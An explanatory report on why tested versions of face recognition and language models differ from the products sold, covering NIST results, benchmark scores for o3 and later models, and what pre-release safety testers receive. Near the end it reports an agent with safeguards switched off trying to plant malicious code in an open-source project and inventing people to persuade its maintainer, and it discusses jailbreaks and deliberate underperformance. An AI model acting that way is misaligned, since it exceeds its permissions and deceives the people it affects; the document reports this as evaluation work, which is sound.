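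The panel said it had used the same basic method as the American Civil Liberties Union's 2018 test of Rekognition. In that test, Rekognition falsely matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of 25,000 arrest photographs. The test used the software's default confidence setting of 80%, but Amazon's Wood later recommended 99% for police work.

However, the two tests measured different things. The civil liberties group searched for politicians among photographs of people who had been arrested, so nearly every match was bound to be false. Clearview's panel searched for politicians in a database that almost certainly contained photographs of them. The panel's perfect result showed that the software was good at finding famous faces, but gave little information about how often it returns false matches when the person is missing from the database. The politicians' photographs were also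 publicly available, so the database may have contained some of the same pictures the panel searched with.

The panel consisted of a former chief judge, an AI entrepreneur and a policy researcher with a background in technology consulting. Their published biographies do not mention experience testing face recognition. In June 2020, Senator Markey complained that Clearview had not committed to an independent assessment by experts in the field, according to a letter published by his office.

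As with unpublished leaderboard scores, absence from NIST's tables does not prove that software is bad. Clearview did well when it finally entered, but until then its police customers had no NIST result to compare with the company's claim of perfect accuracy.

### Choosing a test and a category

Clearview first entered the one-to-one test, although police use its product for one-to-many searches. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, gave two reasons in Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle*. When the company began the process, NIST required developers to pass the one-to-one test before entering the one-to-many test, and only the one-to-one test gave results by race. He said Clearview had already committed to the one-to-one test by the time NIST dropped the requirement in August 2021.

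Clearview's choice therefore seems to have had more to do with NIST's rules than with avoiding the harder task, and the company entered the one-to-many test soon afterwards. But its first results did not show how well the software would search a large database. Ton-That also said the company was still rolling out the tested algorithm, so not all customers were using it yet.

Developers can also choose which results to advertise. NIST ranks algorithms separately for different kinds of photographs, such as police mugshots, visa photographs and pictures taken at border crossings. Some categories pair photographs taken many years apart or show faces from the side. In March 2026, one algorithm from the American company ROC came fourth for mugshots but 14th for comparing border photographs with visa-style photographs of faces turned well to the side.

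NIST also reports one-to-many test results for different ways of using the software. In "investigation" mode, the software returns the most similar faces for someone to examine, while in "identification" mode it returns only matches above a threshold. After its first one-to-many results in 2021, Clearview AI announced that it "again ranks No. 1 in U.S.", based on investigation mode. Its results were strongest in that mode, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview joins leaders in NIST face biometrics accuracy testing*.

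Investigation mode is a reasonable choice for Clearview because police use its product to find leads, but a customer that wants automatic alerts would need the other results. An accurate claim to rank first can therefore mislead a buyer if it omits the category or applies only to companies from one country.

### IntelliVision's claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, has used NIST's results to challenge the developer IntelliVision. The company sold face recognition software used in home security systems and smart home control panels. It told potential customers that the software was among the most accurate on the market, and its website claimed "zero gender or racial bias".

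IntelliVision submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The FTC noted in its complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, that none was among the 100 algorithms with the lowest false non-match rates as of December 19, 2023. NIST also found that the algorithms' error rates differed by sex and region of birth. IntelliVision claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces, but it had used pictures of about 100,000 people, along with altered copies of those pictures.

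IntelliVision's 2022 entry ranked 74th in one category of the one-to-many test and 95th in another, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. The company could truthfully have advertised that it placed in the top 100, but not that it had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market.

The FTC did not state in its complaint whether NIST had tested the same algorithms that the home security products used. This matters less than it may seem, because developers have every reason to send NIST their best work, so a poor result is fairly strong evidence that the product is not among the best either. A good result is weaker evidence about the product, because the developer may sell something less accurate. A poor result would also be weaker evidence if the developer had greatly improved its product since its last entry, but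 IntelliVision's last entry was in December 2023, shortly before it stopped making some of the disputed claims.

Staying out of NIST's test would not necessarily have protected IntelliVision, because the FTC also alleged that the company had no testing to support its claims, and that allegation does not depend on NIST's rankings. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) addresses the claim about bias. Ferguson did not think that unequal error rates were necessarily the right definition of bias. But because IntelliVision had not defined the word, he thought it had to be able to support every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates.

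The FTC announced the complaint and a proposed settlement in December 2024 and approved the final order in January 2025 by a vote of 5–0. The order bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy and from making any claim about the software's effectiveness or lack of bias without "competent and reliable testing" to support it. Each violation can cost up to $51,744.

### Three Cognitec algorithms

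British police were using one algorithm from the German company Cognitec while the company was selling a newer one and NIST had tested a third. The Police National Database has offered face recognition since 2013. Police use it to compare images from sources such as security cameras and phones with about 19 million custody photographs. They carry out around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

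The differences between the three algorithms emerged in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*:

| Where it was | Algorithm | Date |
|---|---|---|
| In use by British police, in FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5 | B12 | Released 2020 |
| Tested by NIST | cognitec_007, from the C series | Submitted 2024 |
| On sale, in FaceVACS-DBScan 5.9 | B16 | Current in 2025 |

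Cognitec develops A, B and C algorithms for different purposes, and they differ in speed, memory use and template size. A company spokeswoman said that cognitec_007 fell between B12 and B16 in accuracy and bias. If so, NIST's result for cognitec_007 would have made the police's software look better than it was and the version on sale look worse.

That ordering comes from Cognitec, which has an interest in persuading customers to upgrade. NIST's records do show that Cognitec's submissions improved. For West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most false matches, the false match rate fell from 1.9% for a 2018 entry to 0.5% for cognitec_007. But these figures are for the algorithms Cognitec sent to NIST and do not show how B12 performed.

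In winter 2023, the British government commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the actual product. The resulting study, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies but including some police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 images. Researchers ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who were not.

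With no threshold, version 5.5 ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, the software also returns candidates when the person is not in the database, and all of them are wrong. The researchers therefore measured both kinds of result at several thresholds. The last four columns give the share of searches for people outside the database that nevertheless returned at least one candidate:

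| Threshold | Right person found | False candidate, all searches | White people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the software returned no false candidates but missed about one in twelve of the people it should have found. The miss rate was 13% for Black people, 9% for white people and 2% for Asian people. At 0.80, it found nearly everyone it should have, but almost 10% of searches for Black women who were not in the database returned someone else, compared with 0.4% for Black men.

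The Home Office reported in its summary that the software found the right person in over 99% of searches at the threshold the police used, but it did not state that threshold. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups were large. The police therefore probably accepted more false candidates to miss fewer suspects.

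Journalists later found evidence that this choice was deliberate. According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police forces complained that a more accurate configuration produced fewer potential suspects, and succeeded in keeping the one known to be biased. A test at a different threshold can therefore mislead even a buyer that knows exactly which algorithm it has.

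The laboratory's results do not apply directly to police work either. The real database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test, which gives the software many more chances to find a false match at the same threshold. The volunteers' photographs were also generally good, while police often search with images from security cameras. However, a trained operator and an investigating officer must check every possible match.

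In NIST's tests, Cognitec's false match rate was highest among older women, but in the laboratory's test, people aged 42 and over had the fewest false candidates, 0.1% at a threshold of 0.80. This may be because three-quarters of the people in the test database were about 40 or younger, so older people had fewer lookalikes in it. The composition of a database can affect error rates even if the algorithm stays the same.

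By the time the government published the study in December 2025, it had bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory had already tested the new algorithm, which the Home Office intended for a new national service. The Home Office said the algorithm could be used at settings with no significant demographic differences, and planned to test it in police operations in early 2026.

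### A licence from 2011

The police in New South Wales, Australia, kept an old Cognitec algorithm for much longer. They licensed it in 2011 and used it until early 2025 without ever buying support or updates. Cognitec says it repeatedly offered updates and the police declined, according to Biometric Update's *NSW Police face questions on use of facial recognition algorithm from 2011*. From 2018, the police also used a system they had adapted from FaceNet, a model Google researchers developed in 2015.

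The police gave no reason for switching off the Cognitec software. The decision followed criticism of the software's demographic bias and an audit that warned of the risks of face recognition, according to Information Age's *NSW Police switch off Cognitec facial recognition*. Biometric Update later reported that cost may have been the main reason.

The critics had also relied on NIST's results. Local media found that Cognitec's technology had misidentified West Africans almost seven times as often as Europeans in a NIST test, according to Biometric Update's *NSW Police abandons Cognitec's facial recognition*. That result must have come from a different algorithm, because no independent figures exist for demographic differences in the police's 2011 algorithm. The police's version was probably worse, given how much Cognitec's later entries improved.

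The developer isn't necessarily to blame for such a mismatch. In both Britain and New South Wales, the company was offering a newer version, but the police continued to use the old one. A rule that developers must submit the product on sale would therefore have helped neither police force.

### What a buyer should ask

Some developers tell customers which product NIST tested. Rank One Computing, now called ROC, said that its NIST entry "rankone-005" corresponded to version 1.17 of its software development kit, the package that customers build into their own systems. The company charged a small maintenance fee that covered all algorithm updates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST testing shows Rank One facial recognition algorithms' combination of speed*.

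This lets a customer compare the version number on its own system with the one NIST tested. The customer still has to trust the company's statement, and a version number does not show the threshold or other settings. But without that statement, a customer may not be able to tell whether a NIST result is relevant to its software.

A buyer can ask for the following before signing a contract:

- **The matching version.** The developer should state in writing which NIST entry, if any, contains the same algorithm as the product, and describe any differences. "We are ranked by NIST" is not an answer, because a company may have entered a different product line or an algorithm that it has not yet released.
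- **Results for the intended use.** A police force that searches a database needs one-to-many results, preferably for similar photographs. It should ask for both error rates at the threshold it plans to use, as well as the rank.
- **Tests under realistic conditions.** The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* advises that any measurement of accuracy should come with an account of how the photographs were obtained. In a later letter published by the Office of Senator Markey, the senator asked Clearview whether an independent auditor had tested its system with poor-quality images and poorly trained users, as may happen in police work.
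- **Terms for updates.** The contract should state who pays for new versions, how long the developer will support the old one and who will test a replacement before it goes into use.

A large buyer can also commission its own test. The National Physical Laboratory has since done one for British police, testing Apollo 4, a Corsight system that scans faces on live video. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* includes the product version in its title, so a police force can check whether it has the same one. Smaller buyers may not be able to afford a test, but they can ask whether another customer has already commissioned one for the same version.

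## Language models that changed between benchmark and release

Users of a language model often have only a product name, so they can't check a version number against a test report, as a police force can with its face recognition software.

A benchmarked model can differ from the released one in five ways:

- Weights: the developer tests one model and releases another, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick.
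- Computing effort: the tested model reasons for longer, or makes more attempts at each question, than the customers' model does.
- Tools and surrounding software: the program around a model, called a harness or scaffold, controls what it can remember, which tools it can use and which filters can block it.
- System prompt: the model gets different standing instructions in the test and in the product.
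- Later updates: the developer changes the weights, settings or software after the score comes out and keeps the same name.

### o3 on ARC-AGI

The best-documented case is OpenAI's reasoning model o3. OpenAI announced it on December 20, 2024, about four months before releasing it, and presented its results on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, had run the test itself on 100 unpublished puzzles. It used two levels of computing effort at OpenAI's direction, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize tested it again and got much lower scores:

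| Version | Tested | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview | December 2024 | 6 attempts per puzzle | 76% |
| o3-preview | December 2024 | 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 88% |
| Released o3 | April 2025 | Low effort | 41% |
| Released o3 | April 2025 | Medium effort | 53% |

The model used about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both December runs, so the extra computing went to more attempts rather than longer reasoning. It raised the score by 12 points. At the prices OpenAI later charged for o3-pro, it also raised the cost per puzzle from $26 to $4,560, compared with the about $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

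The drop after release is too large to be explained by chance. The preview's lower score was 23 points above the released model's higher score, a difference of about three and a half standard errors on a test of 100 puzzles. The released model also failed to return answers to seven puzzles at medium effort, and ARC Prize counted the missing answers as wrong. If all seven had been right, the gap would still be 16 points.

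At high effort, the released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard because the model tended to return the easier puzzles first. With about 30 correct answers and 63 missing ones, its score on all 100 puzzles could have been anywhere from about 30% to 93%. The test therefore did not establish whether the released o3 could match the preview at its highest setting.

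### What OpenAI changed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists five differences, based on what OpenAI had told it:

1. The released o3 was a different model from the preview.
2. The preview handled only text, while the released model also accepted images.
3. Customers could not get as much computing effort as the preview had used.
4. OpenAI had trained the preview on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It had not trained the released model on them directly, though ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because many of the puzzles are public.
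5. OpenAI had fine-tuned the released model for chat and use in products.

OpenAI described the released o3 as a smaller model with a different architecture, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

ARC Prize's two posts describe the training data differently. In December it wrote that OpenAI had used 75% of the public training set, but in April it wrote 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". Taken literally, the April wording could include puzzles from the test. The December wording is more precise and probably correct.

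The changes all came at once, so it is impossible to say how much each one lowered the score. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without the ARC training, so nobody outside OpenAI could measure what that training added. The December runs show that effort affected the score, but "low effort" in the released model did not use the same amount of computing as the preview's cheaper setting. Separating the effect of effort from that of the weights would require running both models under the same conditions, and customers never had access to the preview.

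### Two scores on FrontierMath

OpenAI's December presentation also included results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. o3 solved just over 25% of them, while models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, and it solved about 10%.

The scores may differ because the model changed. Crouse (2025) notes in *OpenAI's o3* that the December score came from a prerelease version, and that the number of problems in FrontierMath had also changed.

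The difference in scores may also come from the amount of computing power used. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said o3 scored over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Gülen (2025). The lower-bound score OpenAI published in December matched Epoch AI's 10%.

That lower score is the most useful evidence because it suggests that the way OpenAI ran the December model could explain the whole gap, moving its result from about 10% to over 25% with no change of weights. A change of weights could still have mattered, since a weaker model tested under more generous conditions could also have scored 10%.

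The evidence also can't separate the effect of effort from that of the surrounding software. OpenAI's results for a smaller model, o3-mini, raised the same problem. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes a comment from Epoch AI suggesting that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computing or a different selection of problems. Epoch AI added, "We lack full insight into their methods."

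The changed problem set probably explains less of the drop in o3's score. If Epoch AI had only added problems, and o3 could solve none of the new ones, the set would have had to grow to two and a half times its original size to bring the score from 25% down to 10%. Replacing easy problems with hard ones could have had a larger effect.

OpenAI could also have tuned o3 for the test because it had access to the problems, though access alone does not show that it did. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and could see the questions and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI held back. Comparing the December model's scores on the 50 withheld problems with its scores on the rest would have been a good check.

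### OpenAI's defence

Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and real-world use. The changes made it "more cost efficient" and "more useful in general", according to Candid.Technology.

The o3 preview's cost and slowness were good reasons to release a different model. Few customers would have paid thousands of dollars for the answer to one puzzle, and a chatbot that took almost 14 minutes to answer, as the preview did at its higher setting, would have suited few everyday tasks. But the change also made the December scores a poor guide to the product. OpenAI had presented them as results for an unreleased model, so anyone who read them as a forecast would have been mistaken. When o3 came out, ARC Prize added a notice to its December post warning that the released version was not the one it had tested.

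Both benchmarks have since become easy for the best models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that its new model scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor on which the released version of o3 had scored under 3%. Astra also scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, apparently missing one of that tier's 41 unpublished problems.

Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

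### One model, two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's launch produced a larger gap in scores than o3's, this time between two tests of the same model. ARC-AGI-3, the newest ARC benchmark, consists of simple games whose rules the model must discover by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The "Provider Adapter" uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

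| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Effort changed scores by up to 45 points in the standard harness but only about 3 in the adapter. The effect depends on the surrounding software, so an evaluator can't apply one general correction for effort to every score.

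OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that a generic harness can make a model look worse than it does in the product. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with two extra settings. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, do neither.

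The argument is strong for people who use those products. ARC Prize also has a sound reason for keeping a standard harness, since it wants to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It now publishes both results.

Readers can still go wrong by comparing scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch table listed Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. A footnote stated that Astra had run in OpenAI's harness, while Sol's score came from the standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site had repeated the comparison without that caveat. Astra still had a very large lead over Sol in the standard harness, at 62.7% to 7.8%.

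### The best score at any setting

OpenAI states under its table that the scores are "the maximum at any effort". A draft it sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches the adapter result at maximum effort. The published 99.9% matches the result at high effort. The difference is only 1.3 percentage points, but a customer who uses one setting for all tasks may not get the best score in every row.

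In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that several other figures had changed after it first appeared on September 3, 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a test of exploiting recent software flaws rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI told her that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy, and that the company might restore the lower one.

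OpenAI did restore it, but gave a different explanation in a footnote. It now called the 5.5% score "an artifact" of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which customers using maximum effort would not face. The first explanation implies that 11.5% overstates what customers get, but the second implies that 5.5% understates it. The benchmark contains only 20 flaws, so the two scores differ by little more than one flaw.

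OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers would be its "best estimate of available model performance". Not all the changes favoured Astra, and some were temporary. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83% and later returned to 87.8%. The test had 41 problems, so the highest and lowest scores were four problems apart. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI told Forlini that last-minute revisions were normal, but that companies should report what had changed in the test. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether a company corrected an error or chose a more flattering setting.

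Safeguards create a similar problem for anyone testing Anthropic's models. When the testing company Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis counted those answers, so its score is for the same mix of two models as in Anthropic's apps. Another tester, Vals AI, published scores both with and without the substitute answers. For two tests in its Astra table, OpenAI instead listed scores from Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, under the name Fable, and disclosed this in a footnote.

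### Changes under the same name

A score can also go out of date while the model's name and weights stay the same. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Made | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 |
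| Bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 |
| System prompt line limiting the length of answers | April 16 | April 20 |

None of these changes affected Anthropic's API, which outside evaluators usually use to access models. A benchmark run through the API would have shown no problem with Opus 4.6 while many Claude Code users were getting worse results from it.

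Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The company had tested the system prompt line for several weeks without seeing a drop. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of tests, and the line lowered the score on one of them by 3%. Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, since some had been using a version for testing new features.

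Users could see and change the effort setting, and Anthropic had announced the new default inside the product, but most people kept the default. A published score at high effort would therefore have been accurate for a setting that most users did not choose.

### ARC Prize's testing policy

ARC Prize has written rules for linking a score to a product. Since introducing its "Verified" programme, it has recognised only scores it obtained itself on hidden puzzles, according to its announcement of the programme.

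Under its current policy, ARC Prize focuses on models that customers can already buy. For each one, it publishes a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning level and token limits. It often tests several reasoning levels and promises to explain any it leaves out. It also labels the harness, the software surrounding the model, used for each ARC-AGI-3 result. Readers can therefore see differences in computing effort and software, but they must still find out which settings their own product uses.

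The policy is weaker on changes to a model's weights. ARC Prize may test a model before release and then publishes the result no later than 30 days after the release. The policy does not require a second test of the released version, although such a test exposed the change in o3. ARC Prize does promise to retest one model "once released" in a note on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The policy also sets no deadline for publishing the score of a model that is never released, although ARC Prize tells developers not to use its tests as a development tool.

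Two further rules limit how much a developer can raise a score. ARC Prize uses a single run, and no run on the semi-private puzzles may cost more than $10,000. The cap would exclude a result like o3-preview's 88%, which cost about $456,000 at o3-pro prices. However, ARC Prize does not seem to apply the cap strictly. Every semi-private run in its Astra table cost more than $17,000, and one cost almost $50,000.

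### MLPerf's deadlines

A stricter model comes from computer hardware. MLPerf, a group of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how fast systems train and run AI models. Chip makers want to publish results for products that are not yet on sale, so MLPerf divides entries into categories. Its 2024 rules define them as follows:

| Category | What the developer must show or do |
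|---|---|
| Available | The system has a price, at least one outside customer has received or rented it, and others can reasonably get it by the submission date |
| Preview | The system must qualify as Available in the first round held at least 140 days later |
| Research, development or internal | The developer may not enter its parts as Available until the round after next or for 221 days, whichever is longer |

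A developer that enters a system in MLPerf's Preview category must enter it again once it is on sale, and the system must perform at least as well as before, allowing for noise. Otherwise MLPerf marks the earlier result as invalid. The long wait in the research category seems meant to stop developers from using the research label to avoid the Preview deadline.

The August 2024 MLPerf Inference round listed AMD's MI300X accelerator as available and its "Turin" processor as a preview, according to insideHPC's *Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google Debut Chips in MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2024). MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* requires anyone who compares results from different categories to identify the difference.

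These rules catch the hardware equivalent of changed weights, where a developer tests a prototype and sells something slower. They also require an Available entry to use software that customers can get, and competitors inspect one another's code before publication. The rules are less useful against changes made after a system has qualified as Available, because they don't require regular retests.

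Under a similar rule, o3-preview's December scores would have counted as previews. OpenAI released o3 within 140 days, but the released model's scores of 41% and 53% would not have matched the earlier ones, so the December results would have become invalid. However, MLPerf compares performance relative to power when an entry includes power measurements, and a similar allowance might have helped OpenAI. If a language model benchmark compared scores at the same cost, a cheaper model with a lower score might pass.

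Arena requires a model with an early score to be identical to the released one. This is stricter than MLPerf's rule, which accepts any product that performs as well. But MLPerf tests the product again, while Arena relies on the developer's written confirmation.

### Dated model names

The simplest safeguard is to publish a score under the name of one fixed model version. Epoch AI's FrontierMath page, for example, refers to "o4-mini-2025-04-16" with high reasoning effort. The developer can point a rolling name such as "o4-mini" to a newer version at any time, but a customer who requests the dated version should get the same weights that were tested.

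A dated name therefore distinguishes versions with different weights, including later updates. It does not show differences in effort, tools or system prompt, so Epoch AI states the effort separately. In the Claude Code case, the model's dated name could have stayed the same throughout. A dated name is also reliable only if the developer keeps its promise not to alter that version, which outsiders can check only by comparing the model's outputs statistically.

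Dated names help programmers more than they help chatbot users, because an app usually shows only a product name. OpenAI says in its Astra announcement that "GPT-5.6 Sol" in the table refers to the version in its API, Codex and ChatGPT Work. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations use a "slightly different" version with the same name.

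## Which version safety testers receive before release

Outside testers who check a model for dangerous abilities often work on a version other than the final product, sometimes because the test requires it and sometimes because the final product does not exist yet. Developers use the results to decide whether a model is safe to release, so a mismatch between the tested and released versions matters more here than in a benchmark table, where a customer may lose some time or money.

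Testers may receive any of four kinds of version:

| Version | What a test of it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | Roughly how capable the new model is, and which faults need fixing | Whether later training added abilities or changed behaviour |
| Release candidate | How the model will behave, if the developer ships it unchanged | How well filters and monitoring work, unless the developer has attached them |
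| Model with reduced safeguards | How much harm the model could do if someone got past its safeguards | How hard it is to get past them |
| Full product | Whether the safeguards stop attackers, and what ordinary users will get | What the model could do without the safeguards |

### Testing abilities and testing safeguards

Tests for dangerous abilities are usually meant to rule those abilities out. If the strongest and least restricted version of a model fails at a dangerous task, a weaker or more restricted version will almost certainly fail too. But a weaker or more restricted version may fail at a task that the strongest version can do. Suppose Larch gives a tester its finished chatbot, and the chatbot refuses a hundred requests for help with growing a dangerous virus. The tester still does not know whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it and refuses to share it. After release,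 anyone who found a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the refusals) could find out.

Helpful-only models, which are trained not to refuse requests, and switched-off filters let testers look directly for the upper limit of a model's capabilities. Charnock and colleagues add that testers who can read a model's reasoning are better able to tell a real limit from a refusal or deliberate underperformance. For GPT-5, OpenAI provided access with and without safeguards to organisations that test for cyberattack and biological skills, and it let several other organisations read the model's reasoning. It also asked biology experts to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and judge how much it would help a novice.

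When a developer publishes a model's weights, somebody else will make the least restricted version by training the refusals away. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI therefore made such a version itself and measured how dangerous it was. Outside experts reviewed the method and the evidence instead of repeating the training, which needs equipment few of them have. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to some of their recommendations.

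An evaluator testing safeguards, on the other hand, needs what the developer will ship, including every model that may answer a user. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a product with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. Smaller versions take over when users reach their usage limits. In OpenAI's own test of known jailbreaks, the reasoning model gave a safe response to 99.5% of prompts about non-violent crime and similar offences, compared with 93.4% for the fast model. The fast model therefore failed about 13 times as often. A tester who received only the reasoning model would have overestimated how well the product resists these attacks.

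Results from the two kinds of test can also look contradictory. In the summer of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of those actions involved Claude Mythos 5 (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. AISI said the setup did not reflect commercial use. The test was good evidence of what the model might do without restrictions, but it could not show how often customers would see such behaviour.

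### What testers have received

Developers and evaluators now often publish the dates of outside tests. Most of the dates below come from METR's reports and from the system cards in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe their safety tests. miclchen collected the relevant passages with help from an AI model in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The dates for Mythos 5.1 come from METR (2026).

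| Model and release date | Tester | Access before release |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | An earlier checkpoint for 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work took a single week |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | METR | First checkpoint on July 10, then three weeks of work |
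| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 29, 2025 | AISI | An early snapshot, 7 days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | AISI | 8 days, starting on November 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | Apollo Research | One checkpoint on January 24 and another on January 26 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Two checkpoints, April 2 to 9 |
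| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

These access periods are only the ones that were disclosed, so they may not be typical. A week of access also leaves less than a week for testing, since evaluators need time to set up software and write reports. Even so, the disclosed periods did not get steadily longer between 2024 and 2026. Several of the longest were for OpenAI's models in 2025, and AISI had less time with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5 a few months earlier.

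In many of these cases, the testers had a checkpoint or a snapshot. A late checkpoint can be identical to the release, but these accounts mostly don't specify whether it was. "Checkpoint" can also refer to versions from very different stages of development. Before releasing GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, OpenAI gave its red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour, several snapshots from different stages of training and safety work, starting in early March. OpenAI's o3 system card mentions both early checkpoints and launch candidates.

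Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, received two checkpoints of Opus 4.6 but did not complete its work on them. It expected the further experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card. If the card had mentioned only that Apollo received the checkpoints, readers might have assumed that it found nothing wrong.

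METR based its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten days of access to the model, during which it could read the model's reasoning. It used that time to run a few tests of its own, including a research task and a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR called the result preliminary. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

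Access can also depend on politics. AISI tested Claude Opus 5 on simulated computer networks for the system card that Anthropic published in July 2026. But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 before the September release, the first time it had left the institute out of testing a leading model before launch. Other companies were still giving AISI access, and Anthropic gave no reason for the change. Restrictions on customers do not explain it, because Anthropic had let AISI test Mythos 5 even though only selected American organisations could use that model.

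Later that month, AISI reportedly missed Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna because of a temporary request from the American government to developers. According to Kelly, officials wanted to review the models first. All three came out on September 22.

### The o1 system card

OpenAI released the full version of its reasoning model o1 in December 2024, along with a system card. Readers soon noticed that o1 appeared to do worse on several tests than o1-preview, the model it was replacing.

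An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon said that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions. He wrote that the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way". He was not sure why OpenAI had not communicated this better, and said that progress was so rapid that the company had to write more system cards. He also said that the tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, not to show off its abilities.

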